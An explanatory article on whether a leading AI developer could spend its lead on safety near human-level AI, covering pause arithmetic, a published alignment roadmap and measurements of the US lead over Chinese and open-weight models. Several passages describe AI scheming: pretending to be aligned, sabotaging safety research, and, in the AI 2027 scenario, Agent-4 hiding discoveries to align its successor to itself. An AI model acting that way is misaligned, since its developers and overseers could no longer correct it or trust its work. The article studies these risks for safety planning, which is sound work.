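# Could a leading AI developer spend its lead on safety near human-level AI?

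## What does it mean to spend a lead on safety?

Spending a lead on safety is a proposed strategy for developing very capable AI, in which the leading developer slows or stops work on more capable systems while it is still ahead of its rivals, and uses the time to make its existing systems safe. Some writers call this "burning" a lead. Many plans for safely handling the arrival of AI that can match human researchers depend on this strategy, and their writers often simply assume the developer will have months to spend.

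A lead is the time a rival would need, at its current pace, to reach what the front-runner can do today. If one company has a system in January that its nearest rival will match in July, the lead is six months. The leader is the developer with the most capable system, released or not, and any developer behind it is a follower. (Companies use their newest models in-house before they sell them, so a ranking of the products on sale can put the wrong company first.)

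Human-level AI here means AI that can do nearly all the work of the people who research and build AI. This is narrower than the usual meaning, since a system could meet it and still be bad at other jobs, such as plumbing. The threshold matters because AI that reaches it could automate AI research, doing most of the work of making better AI systems. The pace of progress would then no longer depend on how many good researchers a company can hire.

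Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Ensuring good behaviour when nobody is checking is the hard part, since a system that behaves well only under observation will pass its tests. At some point, called the handoff, people may no longer be able to follow the work, so a developer lets AI systems run further AI development and safety work. If those systems are misaligned, the developer can neither trust them nor easily correct them. The purpose of spending the lead is to get alignment right before the handoff, or at least to find out that the system is misaligned.

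Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes burning a lead from dropping out of the race. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but writes there only for himself.) A developer that burns its lead slows down while it can do so without falling behind, whereas one that drops out slows down knowing that others will pass it. Both are unilateral pauses, in which one developer slows down regardless of what the others do. The alternative is coordinated pacing, in which several developers or countries agree to slow down and can verify that the others have done so. A unilateral pause is appealing mainly because it needs nobody else's consent. But "you only have as much time as your lead has bought you", as Carlsmith writes, and that may not be much if everybody is racing, some of them precisely to have a lead to burn.

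### Four things people call a pause

People use the word "pause" for at least four different decisions, and some of them spend no lead at all.

A developer can withhold a finished model from the public, which prevents outsiders from misusing it and rivals from training on its answers. But the company's own researchers can still use the model, perhaps to build the next one, so the developer's lead may well grow.

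A developer can also stop one training run, for example because the model has begun to cheat on its tasks, while continuing its other runs and its research. It then loses only as much of its lead as that run was contributing.

Stopping all capability work is a much bigger step. The leader starts no new training runs for stronger models and does no research into how to make them stronger, so its capabilities stay fixed while followers narrow the gap. The training pauses of 2026 were only partial.

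Finally, a developer can move staff and computing power to safety. It might do this while stopping capability work completely or only slowing it down. Stopping without this move would leave expensive staff and chips idle and do little for safety.

A simple calculation gives a first estimate of how quickly a slowdown uses up a lead. Suppose the leader and its nearest follower would normally advance at the same pace. Let *L* be the lead in months, and let *s* be the leader's speed during the slowdown as a fraction of the follower's. After *t* months the remaining lead is *L* − (1 − *s*)*t*, so it runs out after *L* / (1 − *s*) months. With a six-month lead, the leader can stop completely (*s* = 0) for six months, go at half speed for twelve, or go at four-fifths speed for thirty before the follower catches up.

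A developer with a six-month lead can stop for six months or work at half speed for twelve before its follower catches up. Working at half speed gives safety researchers twice as long, but the systems they study keep changing and end up six months more advanced than at the start. During a complete stop, they can spend all their time on the same system. A leader that wants to stay ahead can use only part of its lead, which leaves less time for safety work in either case.

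The formula also holds the follower's pace fixed. The follower could speed up by copying or stealing the leader's work or by automating its own research, and any of these would shorten the pause.

### A chain of six conditions

For the strategy to work, six things have to be true of the same developer at about the same time:

1. It is far enough ahead for the time to be useful.
2. It knows that it is ahead, and roughly by how much.
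3. It recognises the dangerous moment when it arrives.
4. It is willing to stop, and able to.
5. It keeps its lead while stopped, in the sense that rivals gain no faster than the calendar allows.
6. It can turn the months into safety.

None of these conditions is absurd, but none is safe to assume. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued against the common view that AI will grow continuously, as industry did, with many projects trading and stealing technology, so that others will always be only slightly behind the front-runner. If that view is right, the first condition fails because no developer will have much of a lead to spend. Openness affects both the size of the lead and how long it lasts. In slides from January of that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) guessed that the gap between the leading developer and the nearest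 follower might be a couple of years if developers shared little, a few months if they shared a lot, and zero if they shared everything, though he put question marks after the first two figures.

Suppose each of the six conditions has an 80 percent chance of holding and they are independent, meaning that whether one holds doesn't affect the chances of the others. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent, so the plan would fail about three times in four even though each condition is likely to hold. The chance that all six hold rises to about 53 percent if each has a 90 percent chance and falls to about 12 percent if each has a 70 percent chance.

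Such chains are common in AI safety plans. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, an online essay, counts eight conditions in the plan that Google published in April 2025, and several resemble the ones above. There must be enough time to work out protections once stronger capabilities appear, somebody must be able to tell which level of capability is dangerous, and Google must put enough of its computing power into alignment when more profitable uses are available. If eight independent conditions each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all eight would hold about 17 percent of the time.

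These products are somewhat suspect because the conditions are not independent, and the dependence can move the answer a long way in either direction. If we know only that each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all six hold could be anything from 0 to 80 percent. It is 80 percent if the failures always coincide. It is 0 if at least one condition always fails, which is possible because the six 20 percent chances of failure add up to more than 100 percent.

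We should expect some of the failures to coincide, because a carefully managed company is more likely to measure its position, notice danger, stop, guard its secrets and use the time well. Suppose the leader is equally likely to be a careful company, with a 95 percent chance of meeting each condition, or a careless one, with a 65 percent chance. The careful company meets every condition 74 percent of the time and the careless one 8 percent. The overall chance is therefore 41 percent, compared with 26 percent if every company had the average 80 percent chance of meeting each condition. With these invented numbers, the result depends more on which company is in front than on anything else in the calculation.

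Having a large lead and being willing to spend it on safety can conflict. A developer may be far ahead because it never slowed down for anything, in which case the size of its lead is evidence that it will not stop. The developer most willing to stop may already have fallen behind because it slowed down earlier.

The choice of six is also somewhat arbitrary. If "willing and able to stop" were split into separate conditions for the chief executive, the board, the investors and the staff, each at 80 percent, the product would fall further although nothing in the world had changed. The correct calculation uses the chance of each condition given that the earlier ones hold, but people who estimate the steps one by one tend to forget this. Most of the conditions can also be partly met, so a leader that meant to use six months and got three has not obviously failed.

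And a broken chain need not mean disaster if there are other ways to succeed. That is the main argument of *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, which calls for plans whose parts still work when one assumption turns out to be false. If three backup routes each have an even chance of working, independently of the others, at least one will work seven times in eight. But assuming independence here makes the odds look better than they are, because the same carelessness could ruin all three backups together. In that case, three backups are not much better than one.

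### Where the idea came from

The idea that a lead could be large and matter enormously goes back at least to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom mainly asked whether one project could get far enough ahead of the rest to dictate the future, which is a different question from whether it could spend its lead on safety. He looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century and found that the second country trailed the first by roughly one month to five years. He thought that whether a gap of that size would be decisive for AI depended on how quickly AI went from human level to far beyond it.

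Bostrom's book mostly treats a lead as a source of power, but it also describes spending one on safety. Bostrom imagined a front-runner six months ahead in emulating human brains on computers. If the emulations were cooperative and patient, and ran 100,000 times faster than a person, they could work on the problem of controlling AI for fifty thousand years of their own time before any competitor caught up. The present plan is nearly the same, with AI systems trained to do research in place of the emulations, though nobody should count on that speed-up. The book also discusses whether a leader should know its position. A leader that knows it is ahead can take extra precautions, but a laggard that knows it is behind has a reason to cut corners. In the simple race models Bostrom described, more information made the outcome worse on average.

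Three years later, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) made the pause explicit. It considered a case in which designing, building and testing a way to control an AI takes six more months after the rest of the system is finished. In a tight race, a team that did this work might simply lose its lead to a less careful one. Bostrom warned that openness would tighten the race and so remove the option of pausing. His warning assumes that a comfortable lead gives a developer that option.

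Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) turns the option into a scenario, drawing heavily on conversations with the researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman. It asks what people should do if transformative AI arrived very soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. "Transformative" AI is, roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In the companion piece, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, a fictional company called Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year, and has more than six months but less than two years to take special measures against misaligned AI.

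Karnofsky assumed those six months to two years so that he could ask what a cautious company should do with them. This is a good way to think through the problem, but it isn't evidence that a real company will have that much time.

Later writers said more about the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", and thought the risks would be greatest in a tight race. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025) put the leader's rivals three to nine months behind and had two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040.

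### Why near human level, and not now

Bostrom's six-month example suggests one reason not to pause for safety work today, which is that some of the work may depend on the details of the finished system. If part of the control mechanism can only be invented or installed once the rest of the AI is highly developed, researchers who stop early, with a much weaker model, will be studying the wrong system.

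Labour is the other large consideration. Carlsmith describes human alignment researchers as scarce and slow, and a system close to human level could do much of their work. A month with thousands of competent AI systems doing this research might achieve as much as years without them, though Carlsmith points out that even they would need that month. He also expects that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, which would make a late pause easier to defend than an early one.

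A developer that wants to spend its lead on safety also has to save it for the dangerous period near human-level AI. If it is six months ahead and pauses for six months today, it will have no lead when that period begins, unless it can build a new one before then.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most developed case for waiting. It models the choice as a patient's decision about when to have risky surgery. Waiting makes the operation safer, but the patient may die of the disease in the meantime. Similarly, delaying superintelligence allows more safety work, but people keep dying of illness and old age that it might have cured. In the version with several phases, safety improves at a moderate rate before human-level systems exist, very fast for a short while once they do, and then more and more slowly. For many settings of the model, the best policy is to move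 quickly to the capability and pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In some settings, it even helps to speed up beforehand.

Much of that result depends on Bostrom's assumptions. The model assumes a burst of fast safety progress after the system exists, and someone who expects safety work to go just as well on today's systems would have much less reason to wait. The model also counts only the interests of people now alive. Anyone who gives weight to future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and comparatively little from a delay, would accept a longer wait. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

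Planning to pause later also creates practical problems. A company that intends to do so has a reason to race now, and so does every competitor with the same intention. Someone then has to recognise when to pause, and there will nearly always be a respectable case for waiting another month. The pause also has to come after the systems have become good enough to do serious alignment research but before they have become dangerous to the company using them. One of the eight conditions in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* is that this interval exists, meaning that an AI useful enough to solve alignment does not already pose an existential threat. If it does, a leader that waits for such an AI before pausing will pause too late.

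## How would a leader spend its lead, step by step?

The most detailed published answer is the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this approach, which it calls Plan A. An explainer from Timewell, a Japanese company, lists the alternatives as sabotaging China's progress (Plan B), spending some of the lead on safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S). The roadmap is mostly about Plan C.

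Most of these labels are older than the scenario. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted plans by how much political will they need and how much time they buy. Plan A buys ten years and Plan B one to three. In Plan C a single company has only its own lead to use, which Greenblatt put at two to nine months. The roadmap, which Greenblatt co-wrote, widens the range to between one and twelve months. (Its authors call it a very rough draft.)

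Plan C assumes that a responsible company is in front and that a rival, American or foreign, would overtake it within those one to twelve months. "Responsible" here means that the company's leaders would take very costly steps to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but still lean towards carrying on and would accept a large risk to improve their chances of winning. Even this may be optimistic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that leaders and staff at AI companies increasingly doubt that they could slow down safely by themselves, and are asking governments and others to rein in the whole field. The roadmap itself predicts that companies will do something much less reasonable than Plan C, and says that misaligned AI might well take over even if a company followed it.

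### From preparation to handoff

The roadmap has four phases. The first, preparation, has already begun. It lasts until AI lets an AI company's researchers do as much work as they would if they were about three times as fast, or until an AI could do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it stood in early 2025. Until then, the models are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research.

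In the second phase of the plan, the company keeps building more capable systems. Scheming, in which an AI might pretend to be aligned while working against its developer, becomes a serious worry, and AI becomes very useful for safety research. The company therefore has to get as much good safety work out of its systems as it can while preventing them from doing serious damage, using monitoring and other safeguards that should work even if the systems are misaligned. The main concern in the plan is that a misaligned AI would secretly shape the next model, since the company will be using AI to build it. The second is that it would sabotage the safety research. The plan also calls for using AI labour to buy more time, for example by developing ways to verify an international agreement or by showing governments evidence of the danger.

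The third phase is the pause. By default, it starts when the company's AI is just capable enough to take over research and safety work if it were aligned. This level is called "Min-H", for minimum handoff. Min-H measures only capability, so a system can reach it while badly misaligned, and the company uses the pause to find and fix any misalignment.

A company may find it hard to tell when it has reached the threshold, because the system has to be good enough at every kind of work the handoff requires. Some of that work, such as deciding on strategy or doing conceptual research on alignment, is very hard to check. If AI is much worse at such work than at programming, it will already be speeding up AI research enormously by the time it reaches the threshold. One author estimated with 80 percent confidence that the speed-up at that point would be between 5 and 100 times, and called even that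 range pretty uncertain. A company that watches only the pace of its own research could therefore stop much too early or much too late.

During the pause, people and AI systems try to rule out scheming, build tests of how the system behaves, and improve the system until it passes them. They have to do this without merely teaching it to pass the tests. When they think the system is trustworthy enough, or when they are running out of time, they hand over to it. In the fourth phase, AI systems build their successors and make the strategic decisions, so the people in the company no longer need an overall strategy of their own.

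### Why wait until the threshold?

A month of lead gives the leader one extra month for safety work whenever the leader spends it, whether by stopping completely or only slowing down. The leader should therefore spend its lead when an extra month of safety work would help most.

The case for pausing late is that AI does more of the safety work as it becomes more capable. In one of the roadmap's estimates, Greenblatt assumes that the speed-up in safety research equals the speed-up in AI research labour raised to the power 0.6. If that labour sped up threefold, safety research would be about 1.9 times as fast, and if it sped up fifteenfold, about 5 times. Safety research speeds up less because much of the work is confused and hard to verify. He expects it to lag slightly further behind after that, but it would still get faster.

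Suppose safety research runs at three times its normal speed in the second phase and eight times at the threshold. (The second number is invented.) A three-month stop would produce as much safety work as nine months at normal speed if the leader stopped in the second phase, and as much as 24 months if it stopped at the threshold.

This argument assumes that the risk of disaster before the threshold is fairly low compared with the risk afterwards, though the roadmap doesn't state this as part of the argument. Suppose pausing late allows 24 months' worth of safety work and gives the handoff a 60 percent chance of going well, while stopping early allows nine months' worth and gives it a 40 percent chance. Suppose also, to favor the early stop, that it would make the climb to the threshold perfectly safe. Pausing late is then still better unless the climb carries more than a one-in-three chance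 of disaster. But if nine months' worth of work gave a 50 percent chance, stopping early would be better once that risk exceeded one in six. The case for a late pause therefore requires that the additional safety work make a large difference and that the risk on the way be tolerable.

The roadmap's second threshold addresses whether AI useful enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to use. This threshold, "Max-C", is the highest level of capability at which safeguards against a misaligned AI still work without too great a burden. The plan works best if Max-C lies above Min-H, because the company can then keep a system under control while finding out whether to trust it. The roadmap describes this as likely but not certain.

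The authors mostly reject going well past Min-H before pausing, even if a more capable AI could do more safety work, because people have to understand the research before they can rely on it, and a smarter AI would spend its time waiting for them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay by Greenblatt, makes a similar point about which system to hand over to. A more capable AI might do the work after handoff 500 times faster than people instead of 20 times. But people would need at least a few months beforehand to make the handoff safe, so the extra speed would save little time overall. The more capable AI would also be harder to align and more likely to scheme.

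### Why keep some of the lead?

The leader can't spend its whole lead before the handoff, because its AI systems will need some of it afterward. They have to make each new generation at least as trustworthy as the last and deal with followers whose AI may be less safe. If a follower has caught up by the handoff, those systems must either build successors faster than they can align them or let the less careful developer overtake them.

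They have several ways out of the race. If keeping AI aligned turns out to be cheap, they can give the method to everybody and rivals will probably use it. If it stays expensive, a rival in a hurry won't, and the leader's systems must outrun the rivals or stop them through regulation, agreements or sabotage. (Sabotage could include the leading company taking over the world, which many people would count as a disaster in itself.)

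In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that AI systems which start out in good shape would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing these risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, though he put a question mark after the number. They might need less than a month if they could quickly gain more time, or far more if alignment were persistently harder than making AI more capable. He expects nobody will know which is true when the company has to decide how much of its lead to keep.

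A company that delays the handoff too long may also keep too little of its lead for its present AI to deal with rivals. It would then have to build a more capable AI, which would use up more of the lead and leave even less time to make the new system safe.

### How might six months be divided?

Suppose a leader is six months ahead as it approaches the threshold, and its follower keeps a steady pace. If the leader reserves one month for after the handoff, it has five months to spend. The schedule below is invented but follows the roadmap's order.

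| Stage | Calendar time | Lead left at the end | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach at half speed | 2 months | 5 months | Tightens security and monitoring before the threshold system exists |
| Complete stop, first part | 1 month | 4 months | Looks for scheming and checks whether its tests are misleading |
| Complete stop, second part | 2 months | 2 months | Retrains and retests the system, with AI doing most of the research |
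| Complete stop, last part | 1 month | 1 month | Runs tests that it has kept aside, and decides whether to hand over |

The slow approach takes two months but uses only one month of lead, because the company still makes a month's progress. With the speed-ups assumed earlier, that extra month is worth three months of ordinary safety work and the four months of stopping are worth 32, for a total of 35. Using all five months at the threshold would give 40, and using the reserve too would give 48, but the follower would then be level with the company at the handoff. Compared with using all five months at the threshold, the slow approach gives up five months' worth of ordinary safety work so that the company's safeguards are ready before its most dangerous system is. This is probably worthwhile if the safeguards would otherwise be late.

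The schedule is fragile. If the lead was really four months, the follower catches up as the last tests begin. If the lead was six months but the follower works a quarter faster throughout, it catches up nearly two weeks before the stop ends. A sensible company would therefore keep re-estimating its lead and decide beforehand what to cut if the lead shrinks.

The system might also fail its last tests. The company could then use its reserve, hand over anyway or let the follower pass, and the alternatives to handing over get worse the longer it waits. Greenblatt accepts that handing over might still be extremely risky when it starts to look better than not doing so. This is where Plan A and Plan C differ most. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Under Plan C, the company can wait only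 until the follower catches up.

### When should the timing change?

A company with a large lead has time to pause before the threshold and again when it reaches it. According to the paper, this is unlikely to happen in Plan C, where no company leads by more than a year.

Poor security can also favour slowing down early. Suppose a Chinese follower makes most of its progress by copying American models and methods, with a delay of three months. When the leader slows down, the follower soon has less to copy and slows down too, so the gap stays at about three months and the slowdown uses up almost none of the lead. One suggestion is that American companies in this position might match the pace that China would manage by default. They might never stop completely, or they might stop only at the threshold. The approach requires the American companies to coordinate, since otherwise a domestic rival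 would overtake any company that slowed down. It also stops working once the follower can make good progress on its own.

If safeguards start to fail before the threshold, the natural response is to stop there, while the company can still control the AI it has. According to the roadmap, however, a company in Plan C would probably do better to accept some risk of losing control early on, so that it has more time to prepare the handoff. This is the most debatable judgement in the roadmap. It treats an early disaster and a late one as equally bad, but an early disaster also rules out other ways things might have gone well in the meantime, such as a rival suffering a setback or governments intervening.

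Other cases favour going past the threshold. The company may have safeguards that still work on a smarter system and let people use what it produces, or it may have good reason to believe its methods prevent scheming at higher levels too. In a desperate case, the company's leaders will continue no matter what the safety team says, and the team has to do what it can with the AI it is given.

The length of the pause should depend on what the company learns during it. Signs of scheming are a reason to lengthen it, and a follower that is closer than expected is a reason to shorten it. The paper argues that a company that catches its AI scheming should also tell the public and keep records that outsiders can check, because rivals and foreign governments may suspect that the company staged the incident.

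The paper predicts that, in practice, companies will build more capable AI too quickly but hand over to it too late. Handing over sounds frightening, while keeping people in charge of increasingly capable systems sounds cautious, so a company may delay the handoff but keep building those systems. People would then gradually lose track of the work, and the handoff would happen without anyone having decided on it or tested for it.

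### Letting a rival pass

The leader could also stop and not start again. The roadmap calls this "self-immolation", and it amounts to what Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. The company would put all its resources into safety and preparing for a handoff, then give the results to whichever developer carried one out. Giving up so much would also show governments and competitors that the company meant what it said about the danger.

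This would remove the deadline for the company's own work but not for the world, because the new leader would still be racing. The authors also doubt that competitors would apply the methods properly, although they warn that a company has an obvious interest in believing this about its competitors. Their main doubt is political, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. The authors therefore think it quite unlikely that any company would choose this option, though they find it plausible that it will look obviously right in hindsight.

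The remaining exits need more time than a company's lead provides. One is to emulate human brains on computers, so that people could work as fast as AI and wouldn't have to trust it. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort after fairly powerful AI arrives, and rates it almost hopeless in Plan C.

### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depicts a much less orderly pause. In September 2027, OpenBrain, the fictional American leader, finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment research. OpenBrain is only two months ahead of DeepCent, its Chinese rival. Agent-4 is already better at AI research than any human, so OpenBrain has probably passed the roadmap's stopping point. It has also let Agent-4 handle its cybersecurity.

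The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to an older model. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind, so nothing happens until a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders, which votes 6–4 to slow down. (In the other ending it votes 6–4 to carry on, so two people changing their minds would be enough to switch from one to the other.)

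OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but cuts off the shared memory the copies use to communicate. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. The researchers question isolated copies, catch them contradicting one another, and conclude that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries so that it can align the next model to itself. The company then shuts Agent-4 down. The replacement, Safer-1, makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can follow its reasoning and would notice if it were plotting. OpenBrain uses it to develop Safer-2, which is aligned, by January 2028.

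DeepCent has caught up by December, so the slowdown uses up the whole lead before OpenBrain has an aligned model. In November the President rescues the plan by using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This gives OpenBrain half of the world's AI computing power, five times DeepCent's share, and by February 2028 it is slightly ahead again. By then, American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40 percent.

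*AI 2027* doesn't recommend this course. It presents it as the most likely way for people to remain in control from that starting point, and says it's very plausible that a real company wouldn't have caught Agent-4 at all. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario by the same group, the AI Futures Project, two strong American competitors trail OpenBrain by only one month. If OpenBrain kept a month of lead in reserve for after the handoff, it would have none to spend before it.

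## How large is the lead today?

The size of a leading AI developer's lead depends on what it is compared with. Judging by released models, its nearest American rival has mostly been zero to three months behind since spring 2025. The best Chinese developer and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) have each usually been four to nine months behind.

These leads matter for different reasons. Another American company, with similar staff and computing power, could overtake a paused leader and keep advancing. The gap to China probably affects whether the American government would tolerate a pause. The gap to open-weight models affects how soon anyone, including criminals, can use abilities like the leader's, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A company that pauses alone stays in front only as long as its smallest lead lasts,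 so if it is seven months ahead of China and one month ahead of another American company, it can pause for only one month before losing first place.

### How to measure a lag

The usual way to measure the lead is to take a follower's score, find when a front-runner first reached it, and count the months since. This requires scores that stay comparable over several years, which a single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) rarely provides. Once every good model scores close to 100 percent, the scores no longer show which is better.

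The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the index gives each benchmark a difficulty (the capability a model needs to score 50 percent) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). A statistical model then finds the difficulties, slopes and capabilities that best predict all the observed scores. This makes it possible to compare models that haven't all taken the same tests, and examiners use similar methods to compare students who sat different papers. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering came out, the best score has risen by about 14 points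 a year, compared with 6 points a year among earlier models.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scores 157.33 in Epoch AI's data. The record stood at 156.22 from 5 February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, until 5 March, when GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 158.55. Kimi K3 therefore came 4.4 months after the frontier first reached its level. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last record-holder that Kimi K3 beats, would give 5.3 months. Either answer is defensible, since no record-holder scored exactly 157.33. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score matters more than this choice. Its 90 percent range runs from 154.74 to 159.70, which would put the lag anywhere from 7.1 months down to 2.8, even if every American score were exactly right.

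The measured lag also depends heavily on the date. On 15 July, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag was 7.1 months. The release of Kimi K3 cut it to 4.4 months the next day. By 1 September, the lag had risen to 5.9 months because no Chinese model in the data had beaten Kimi K3. A lag measured just after a major Chinese release is therefore near its low point, and swings like these can occur even if research on both sides continues at a steady pace.

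A gap in percentage points or percent can't stand in for one in months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But Kimi K3's index score was also about 3 percent below the American record when it came out, and that was worth more than four months. (The zero point of the index is arbitrary, so a percentage of it means very little.)

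This method also measures a past lag, whereas a lead depends on how long the rival will need to catch up. The two are equal if both developers advance at the same steady pace, but the past lag understates the lead if the leader has recently pulled away.

### China and open-weight models

The lead over China is nearly the same as the lead over open-weight models because, as Epoch AI points out, almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed.

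Several groups have estimated the size of the lead. Epoch AI has a general index and a separate measure of cybersecurity skills, and it lists its findings in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a later model from another Chinese company. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an online study, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks.

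| Source and date | What it compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2023 | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average, or 6 on a stricter rule |
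| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 8 to 10 on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for what counts as catching up. For its May figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day of the year and looked for the most recent record-holder that was not clearly better. It recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule favors the follower, and requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average lag from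 four months to six. The average gap of 8 points gives a similar answer, since it equals nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. For planning, six months is therefore the better of Epoch's two estimates.

In its comparison with China, Epoch AI treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month gap at the top of the range comes from the start of the period, when GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. Planning on a gap that long now would be a mistake.

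The choice of tests matters at least as much as the rule. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum, within three percentage points of each other. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software tools in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

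The 17-benchmark study found the same pattern more widely. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, mostly five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them 4.3 months later. The gap was smallest around that time, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that it has grown since. The lag was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, as on public ones. This is probably because open-model developers train on public test questions, or at least tune their models towards them.

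The private figures may be somewhat too high, however. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, which would favor the closed models. On the other hand, the study's own guess is that the gap is larger on real work than on any benchmark, because the big closed developers have more business customers and pay less attention to test scores. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, made a similar argument about public tests. He expected open models to stay six to nine months behind, even though he is a prominent advocate of them.

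The best evidence for the opposite view came from Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both only weeks old, at front-end coding (programming what a user sees on a web page). Using the popular index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, and that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 if the trends held. But 58 percent of that index consists of short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. On the broader ECI, scaling01 found a lag of about five months and no sign that Chinese models would ever overtake American ones.

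Government tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills also found a wide gap. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, whereas the best models succeeded in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so a follower that is months behind on average can occasionally do what the leaders do reliably.

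So the lead had been "erased" in some kinds of programming but not in capability overall. A later report, Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, said in late November that Chinese models might instead fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

### The nearest American rival

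First place among released models changed hands five times between the end of March 2025 and June 2026. The dates and scores come from Epoch AI, whose data end on 1 September 2026.

| Took first place | Developer and model | Held it for | Margin over the old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 days | 2.0 points |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | 216 days | 2.4 points |
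| 18 November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 23 days | 2.8 points |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 days | 2.0 points |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | at least 84 days | 0.8 points |

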